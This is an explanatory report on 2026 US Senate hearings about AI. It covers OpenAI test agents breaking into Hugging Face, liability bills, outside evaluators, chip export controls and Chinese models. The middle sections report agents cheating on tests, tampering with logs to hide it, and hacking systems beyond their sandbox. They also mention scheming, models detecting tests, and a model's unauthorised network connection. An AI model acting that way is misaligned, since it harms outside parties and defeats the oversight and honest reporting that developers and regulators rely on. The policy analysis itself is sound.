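On September 14, 2026, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. In *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security*, Elkind (2023) reported that defense and intelligence officials were due to give all 100 senators the first classified briefing of this kind on AI in July 2023, when Schumer was majority leader.

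A closed briefing can reach senators outside the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, and officials can tell them things they could not say at an open hearing. But a senator who learns something alarming there cannot repeat it to voters, and outside specialists cannot point out mistakes in the evidence. The administration also largely controls what senators hear, whereas at an open hearing the other party can ask for a witness who disagrees.

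Warner's remark about Mythos became public without the evidence behind it. Rudd did not explain publicly what he had meant. The officials who corrected the remark would not give their names and may have wanted to make classified networks sound safer. Members without access to the test results had to choose between Warner's memory and the unnamed officials' denial.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who have both testified to Congress on technology policy, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the Senate should do its AI work in public. They say Schumer's private forums of 2023 contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. That is possible, but Blumenthal and Hawley held open hearings on AI in the same Congress, and their framework did not become law either.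 Hickok and Rotenberg's argument about accountability is stronger, since people cannot assess claims they never hear.

Some secrets are necessary. A list of the flaws that Mythos found would help anyone attacking the same systems, and if the NSA published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Much of what Congress needs is less sensitive. The government could disclose how many models it has delayed, for how long and on what legal grounds, without revealing how to attack any system.

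In August, the five senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex only if necessary. Most of their questions were about procedure, including how officials distinguish a single jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release. In December, VandeHei was still not entirely sure why the administration kept its stricter oversight hidden.

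## The Senate hearing of September 2026 on AI agents acting without permission

About two weeks after Schumer asked for a classified briefing on AI, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a public hearing on an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI system that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, for example by browsing the web, running code or logging in to other programs.

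Josh Hawley chaired the hearing on September 30, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was the senior Democrat. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses. Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research head groups that test AI models. Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette is from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

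### The breach of Hugging Face

Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The agents found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of this larger effort.

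OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, some of them had impossible tasks and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's server. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this was a case of "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". On this account, the agents targeted Hugging Face as a means of getting good scores.

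The breach mattered because it affected a real company that had no part in OpenAI's test, whereas Clark's blackmail example of 2025 came from an experiment with a fictional company.

OpenAI said that an internal research model was the main cause, so checks required by law shortly before a model's public release would have come too late. Kokotajlo added that the agents had apparently gone through some alignment training, which teaches a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If so, a regulator could not safely approve a model on such scores alone.

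OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own internal networks more than once. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had reached outside networks during internal tests, apparently on a smaller scale. Researchers later found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had left on an obscure German wiki since May. Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them.

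Specialists disagree about the cause. AI safety researchers mostly blame a failure of alignment, while many cybersecurity practitioners blame a company for skipping basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach but will not contain more capable agents without further investment. If that is right, Congress could require the known precautions now while researchers work on better ones.

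### Altman's absence and the voluntary pledge

On September 9, Hawley had written to Sam Altman that OpenAI "redacted many important details" about the incident and had recklessly continued testing after detecting rogue behavior. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate.

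Hawley also invited Altman to testify, but Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but with nobody from OpenAI on the panel, senators could not ask the company in public why it had continued testing.

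The day before the hearing, Altman and other executives signed the voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to ensure that they were "not just empty declarations".

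Blumenthal was right that courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. But the companies may still keep their promises, and at least one soon took a step toward doing so.

### What Painter and Hobbhahn wanted outsiders to see

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He said agents could now finish tasks that would take human experts days. They work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the federal government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave.

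METR's own investigation showed why Painter wanted more disclosure. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, limited records for six days. The attack on OpenAI's internal networks fell outside the period those records covered, so the investigators did not evaluate it further. Painter's figures are therefore good evidence about one incident, but not about how often such incidents happen.

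Kokotajlo compared METR's position to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Common Dreams reported a call for a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after an accident. Such a body would go further than the disclosure Painter requested, because companies could no longer decide how much investigators see.

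Disclosure had some appeal on both sides. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. Incident reports need not delay a release, so competition with China is little reason to oppose them. A detailed account of weak safeguards could help an attacker, but a company could give the sensitive parts to the government in private.

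Hobbhahn spoke mainly about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. He said that models were improving faster than the methods for monitoring and controlling them. His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude made the code for training a small model three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Those figures show rapid progress in one skill useful for building AI, but they do not measure deception. His evidence for scheming came from separate research and from incidents like the July breach.

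He asked Congress to consider requiring "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. A test just before release would miss an internal model like the one behind the July breach, but these researchers could examine it. He also wanted better monitoring, and rules to preserve a readable record of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

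The record of a model's reasoning is already becoming less reliable. Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", meaning it had already happened, because the year before researchers had seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. He said developers could train another model to interpret such reasoning, but that this seemed "a very brittle solution". A law could require companies to keep these records, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people will be able to understand them.

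Companies adopted part of Hobbhahn's main proposal without a law. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Apollo and METR. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

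Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that in both cases the developer keeps considerable control over what outsiders examine and what the public learns. A legal requirement could set minimum terms. Apollo would probably gain work from such a requirement, so Congress should not rely on Apollo's advice alone when writing those terms.

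### Hawley's case for liability

In 2023, Hawley had preferred lawsuits to a new agency, and he returned to that idea at the hearing. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

Hawley took no position on whether AI might destroy humanity. He was angry at executives who warned that their technology could get out of control and then asked for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he rejected both requests and predicted that companies would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable for the damage.

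On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for those who run agents and those who build them:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
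- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing hacking offenses.

Liability under the bill depends on fault, although some reports of the hearing described Hawley as seeking strict liability. A developer with reasonable safeguards could escape liability even if its agent did great damage. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

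Ohm thought existing law could cover some cases. Victims might sue for negligence or under product liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected years of confusing court decisions and warned that criminal laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for people. He also suggested amending the hacking law so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

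The Hugging Face breach shows how the two standards could differ. OpenAI built and ran the agents. Hawley's claim that OpenAI kept testing after warning signs could support a finding of recklessness, as could the view that known precautions would have worked. Ohm's strict rule might not have applied, because no injuries were reported and a court might not count a code-sharing site as critical infrastructure. A better-protected company whose agents caused a death might have a defense under Hawley's bill but not under Ohm's rule.

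Courts may soon test existing law. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

Under the liability rules in Hawley's bill, a company decides for itself whether to proceed, rather than waiting for an official to license it, and a court examines the decision after something has gone wrong. Because there is no waiting period, a careful company can move as fast as its own testing allows, which makes liability easier than licensing to reconcile with the competition argument. A company that fears prison sentences for its executives may still slow down, but only to the extent that it thinks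 its own product is dangerous.

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed. It deters a company from causing damage it could afford to pay for, but payment cannot undo an epidemic, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate its victims. Criminal penalties help in the case of bankruptcy because they apply to executives personally. Victims also need evidence of what a company knew, which is hard to get if nobody outside can see its records. Painter's disclosure proposal would therefore make Hawley's bill more effective.

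The law firm Dickinson Wright noted in November that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can shift costs between a provider and its customer, but it cannot normally bind an outsider like Hugging Face that never signed it. In October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a House bill that would make it easier for such outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

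Hawley proposed testing as well as liability. Another of his bills, co-sponsored by Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control, and Blumenthal urged support for it at the hearing. Testing could catch some dangers before they cause harm that leads to lawsuits.

### Gaudette's evidence from water utilities

Gaudette was the only witness who focused on the targets of attacks. He told senators that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. He said it was not necessarily creating new methods of attack.

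His example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that controlled the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced the default passwords. A person chose that target, so this was misuse rather than loss of control, but replacing default passwords would also help against an agent acting without permission.

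Gaudette said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well. He asked Congress to update the laws on sharing threat information and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. His proposals would help against attacks by criminals, foreign states or escaped American AI agents, and would put no limits on AI developers. One foiled attack is not enough evidence to judge how often simple precautions will work.

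On November 18, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the White House for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for autonomous agents. They wrote that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy", according to bdnews24's *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

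### Kokotajlo's proposal to move computing power

Kokotajlo was more worried about what companies would build next. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, with AI systems designing and training their successors. AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies. If they automated the rest, he expected swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like a company's board of directors, relying on explanations from the AI systems to understand what was happening.

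In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent, which he called a personal guess. Hobbhahn, who like Kokotajlo studies the subject closely, also thought that leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

Kokotajlo's argument depended more on whether people would notice a problem in time than on the date. He gave three reasons to doubt that they would. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so tests are becoming less useful for predicting how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming harder to use as a check. They are also getting much better at hacking, which could help them hide the evidence, as the agents had tried to do in July.

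He proposed to slow the race by limiting the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Recent estimates put that share at about half for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it fell to, for example, 10 percent, he said, automation would come much more slowly, and the companies could use the rest of their computing power to serve customers, lower prices and study safety.

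Such a limit would at first cut a company's research computing from half of its total computing power to 10 percent, a fifth of the current level. But if the total then grew fivefold, 10 percent of it would equal the amount the company uses for research today. The limit would therefore delay automation without stopping it, unless Congress also restricted total computing power or kept lowering the share.

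The rule would also be hard to enforce. A company could describe the same training run as product development, safety work or research into automation, and the government would need people inside who could tell the difference. Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, which would be a necessary first step. He suggested that the public could judge success by whether progress toward automated research at the two companies slowed.

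Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all endorsed the need to "pace the frontier", but Kokotajlo said they had not yet paced it in any meaningful way. One obstacle is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and Hawley had just ruled out an exemption. Without one, the government would have to impose any joint slowdown itself, as Kokotajlo wanted.

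### Peters, Ernst and Gallego on China

The competition argument applies more strongly to Kokotajlo's proposal than to anything else the witnesses suggested, because the proposal is meant to slow American developers. Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". If the United States slowed AI development and China set no similar limits, American companies could fall behind.

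Peters identified a real disadvantage of slowing down alone. But it is a much weaker objection to Painter's disclosure rules or Gaudette's help for utilities, which would barely slow research. It also leaves open how much of its lead the United States would lose, and whether that loss would be worse than the risk of going faster. LaCasse reported that Kokotajlo thought his approach could slow China's progress too. For example, Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have weaker American models to copy, though this would not slow the research that Chinese companies do independently.

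Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted the United States to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the country had to stay competitive.

Ernst's prediction is plausible if the United States pauses alone. China might act differently under an agreement, or if an accident frightened both governments. The prediction also has little bearing on the main proposals at the hearing, since even Kokotajlo wanted to move computing power to other uses rather than halt AI development. An American lead would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from a leading American company.

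Gallego challenged the assumption about Beijing by asking whether a country that "has severely restricted the internet and social media" was suddenly going to let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society. That record of control is a good reason to think Chinese leaders would want to restrain agents that nobody controls, to protect their own power. Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that Beijing already regulated its AI companies heavily.

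A government that censors the internet can still push its laboratories to build more capable models as fast as possible. It could keep agents away from the public while its military or its leading companies experiment with them. It might also want to control those agents and fail, as OpenAI had in July. Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited a case in which Qwen, a Chinese-developed model, tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China during a test by the Canadian company Cohere. Their letter did not establish whether this was a loss of control or something the model's developers intended.

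Ernst and Gallego could therefore both be right if China keeps advancing its models while limiting what agents may do. Gallego's point is also relevant to the dilemma Peters described, which depends on China setting no limits of its own. If Chinese leaders fear uncontrolled agents as much as Gallego supposed, the two governments have a shared interest they could negotiate over. None of the five witnesses specialized in China, so the subcommittee heard no expert evidence on how likely that was.

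## The Senate hearings of 2026 on chips and Chinese models

Peters and Ernst cited China as a reason not to slow American AI developers. In the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, senators cited the same rivalry when they argued for stopping American chip makers from selling China the hardware it needs to catch up. The committee held a broad hearing on AI and the economy on June 11, 2026, and questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls on December 3.

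### Why advanced chips matter

A developer trains a frontier model by running calculations on many thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months. A developer with fewer or slower chips must train a smaller model, wait longer or try fewer ideas. Developers also need chips after training, because producing each answer takes more computation.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, argued for export controls at the June hearing. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, called computing power China's "principal chokepoint". He said Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

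Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is holding them back.

These figures compare hardware rather than models. Better algorithms can partly make up for scarce chips, as Su told the Senate in 2025.

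The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but it has changed which chips they can buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more capable H200, but not chips from the next generation, Blackwell.

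### How computing power reaches China anyway

Smugglers can send chips to China through other countries. Feith cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade. In March 2026, a federal indictment accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

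Chinese companies can also buy through intermediaries. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions, but a listed company may have a subsidiary that is not on it. In 2025 the department issued a rule extending the restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

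Another gap opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule. The rule limited sales to friendly countries and also restricted Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Feith said the administration had not formally replaced it, so a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell chips that its parent could not. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said such sales need a license.

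A Chinese developer can rent computing power without moving any chips, by training a model over the internet on chips in Southeast Asia or even Virginia. Commerce issued an interim rule on this in November 2026. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule requires licenses for certain shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data center may also need a license before it uses chips it already has for such a customer.

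### The June hearing

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wanted to reduce major risks without "hampering innovation or pushing it overseas", according to the committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026). He said businesses, not government bureaucracy, would find ways for AI to lower families' costs. He asked for a clear export policy that would let American companies compete abroad without arming the country's adversaries.

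Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). He and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China. Warren had invited Huang to the hearing, but he declined.

Warren asked Feith how worried the country should be, and he said "very worried". According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), he mentioned China's military and domestic repression, then added that Chinese cloud companies could use American chips to win customers in other countries. Like Smith in 2025, Feith wanted the world to adopt American technology, but he thought selling chips to China would make that harder.

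Feith saw no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home, and said America would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. He called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI hacking could become, and expected similar surprises in biology. He cited this as a reason to keep chips from China, but proposed no safety rule for American models. That makes sense if the main danger is a hostile state with powerful AI, but export controls would not stop a criminal in the United States from misusing an American model. At the same hearing, Warner cited Mythos as a reason for mandatory testing.

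Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was worried about a race between American companies. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) wrote that they were borrowing heavily to build artificial general intelligence first and taking risks that the public would share. She cited the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend between them in 2026, and the many deals that depended on future revenue at a few AI developers. But the same pressure could also lead a company to cut its safety testing, and limits on sales to China would not relieve it.

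### The argument for selling chips to China

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include chip makers and AI developers, argued that foreign sales pay for American research. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, said about three-quarters of the US chip industry's sales in 2023 were abroad. He wanted Congress to leave technical limits to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rather than write them into law for years ahead, because Congress could not predict how chips would develop. He also wanted to increase the bureau's budget by 90 percent.

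Huang has often argued that the controls do not work. In December 2025 he told reporters they had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would refuse weakened chips (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). In 2026 he said China already had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei, after a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*).

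Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips build their software around them and come to depend on an American supplier. If these developers cannot buy the chips, supporters say, their money and engineering effort go to Huawei, which then improves faster. Su had made a similar point in 2025 about allies who could not get American chips.

Feith replied that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. It had built strong industries in high-speed rail, solar power, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. He also said Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia, and took China's complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls were working.

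His examples are good evidence about Beijing's intentions, but they do not rule out that controls affect the pace. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. The controls help the United States only if the computing power China loses now matters more than the extra effort it puts into its own chips. The production estimates suggest that it does so far, though the balance could change if Huawei learns to make good chips in large numbers.

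Feith also reported that no H200s had reached China by April 2026, four months after Trump allowed the sales. He suspected that some Chinese officials wanted to force developers to use Huawei's chips. If he was right, the argument about dependence is weaker, because the Chinese government would not let its companies rely on Nvidia even when they could buy its chips.

The research-funding argument has a similar problem, because Flynn's figure covers sales to every foreign country and so reveals little about sales to China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia has still released Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

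Flynn and Feith both wanted the allies to adopt controls similar to America's on selling chipmaking machines to China. American companies face tighter limits on these sales than their Dutch and Japanese competitors do, so China can often buy from those competitors instead. Feith thought this might be the most important export issue, because a finished chip gives China computing power today, but the machines would let it make its own chips for years.

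### What the licensing records show

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of chip licenses for China. From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved sales of 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

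The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says aid China's military. But Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on the list when Commerce approved the licenses. The Pentagon briefly added the other three in February, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June.

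Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Lau and colleagues reported that none had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The records are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to sell than of how much computing power China gained. An H200 is at least as powerful as an H100, so if all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling up to 2025. The applications for 3.4 million chips are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China had all it needed.

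### Huang's testimony in December

The December hearing followed weeks of reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Scott spoke very differently about business this time, asking whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option. He listed smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and rented computing power as ways around the controls. If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut".

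Warren kept export controls separate from the dispute over domestic AI rules. She promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she said that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had not met one American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. That distinction helps explain why chip bills can win votes from members who disagree about safety testing or licenses.

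Huang admitted that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He blamed a long and complicated supply chain. Other companies put Nvidia's chips into computers and sell them to data centers, where the machines may stay in boxes for months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quoted him as saying that diversion could happen at "our customers' customers' customer".

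Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had obeyed export law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Warren reminded Huang that in November 2025 he had said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of chips to China. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. His reply was narrower than the statement Warren quoted because it covered only one customer.

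Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Huang said Nvidia had come to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", so its general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia still had no proof of smuggling. His account supports his claim that a seller cannot control everything, but it also shows the weakness of relying on the seller to detect smuggling, since it can inspect only as much as a customer permits.

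Senators connected Nvidia's enforcement to Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China has denied this. Jensen Huang said he did not believe it and did not think he had given her sensitive information. Ruben Gallego pointed out that the relationship was under way when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang said he learned of that decision only later.

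The government's enforcement also came under suspicion. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

Teter had answered House members' questions in private the day before Huang testified to the Senate. Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested edits to the conditions for H200 sales, and Teter had explained the Chinese companies' position to US agencies, according to a committee summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that officials have long discussed proposed conditions with companies applying for licenses. It is unclear whether the department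 accepted any of the edits.

Chris Van Hollen said Huang's closeness to Trump had compromised national security. Huang said Trump had expected nothing in return for helping him get his job back after he briefly resigned in November. The committee is due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in private on December 17.

### Chinese models inside American companies

Export controls on chips cannot withdraw a model that a Chinese company has already published. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China issued a joint report on the use of such models in the United States. Over seven months, the committees had obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

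The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name.

According to the report, the Chinese models are popular because they are cheap, customers can adapt them, and they perform nearly as well as the best American systems. The committees concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance.

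Chinese policy also helps. The government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds and subsidized computing power help developers bear heavy losses. Giving models away may also suit developers who are short of chips, since customers then run the models on their own hardware. In its five main findings, the report does not attribute China's success to American safety rules, and Congress had passed no such rules for frontier models.

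The chairmen compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. The comparison is a fair warning that replacing a cheap product can be expensive, but a company can keep running an open-weight model on its own computers even if the developer changes its terms. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered, the restrictions would mainly affect later versions.

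The security evidence is more worrying. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A testing law for American developers would not have stopped the model's release, and export restrictions did not stop it either, even though Zhipu was already on the Entity List.

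### How distillation weakens chip controls

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer catch up without doing all the research itself. The joint report says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their location to distill American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

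Showing that a developer copied answers is easier than measuring how much of its model's ability came from them. A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train the new model and run it for customers. Export controls can therefore slow a company that copies, though less than if it had to discover every method itself.

If the committees are right about how much Chinese developers copy, American progress also helps China, because each new American model gives Chinese companies something better to copy. American developers would then gain less of a lead by moving faster than supporters of speed expect. Protecting models from distillation could preserve more of that lead without slowing American research.

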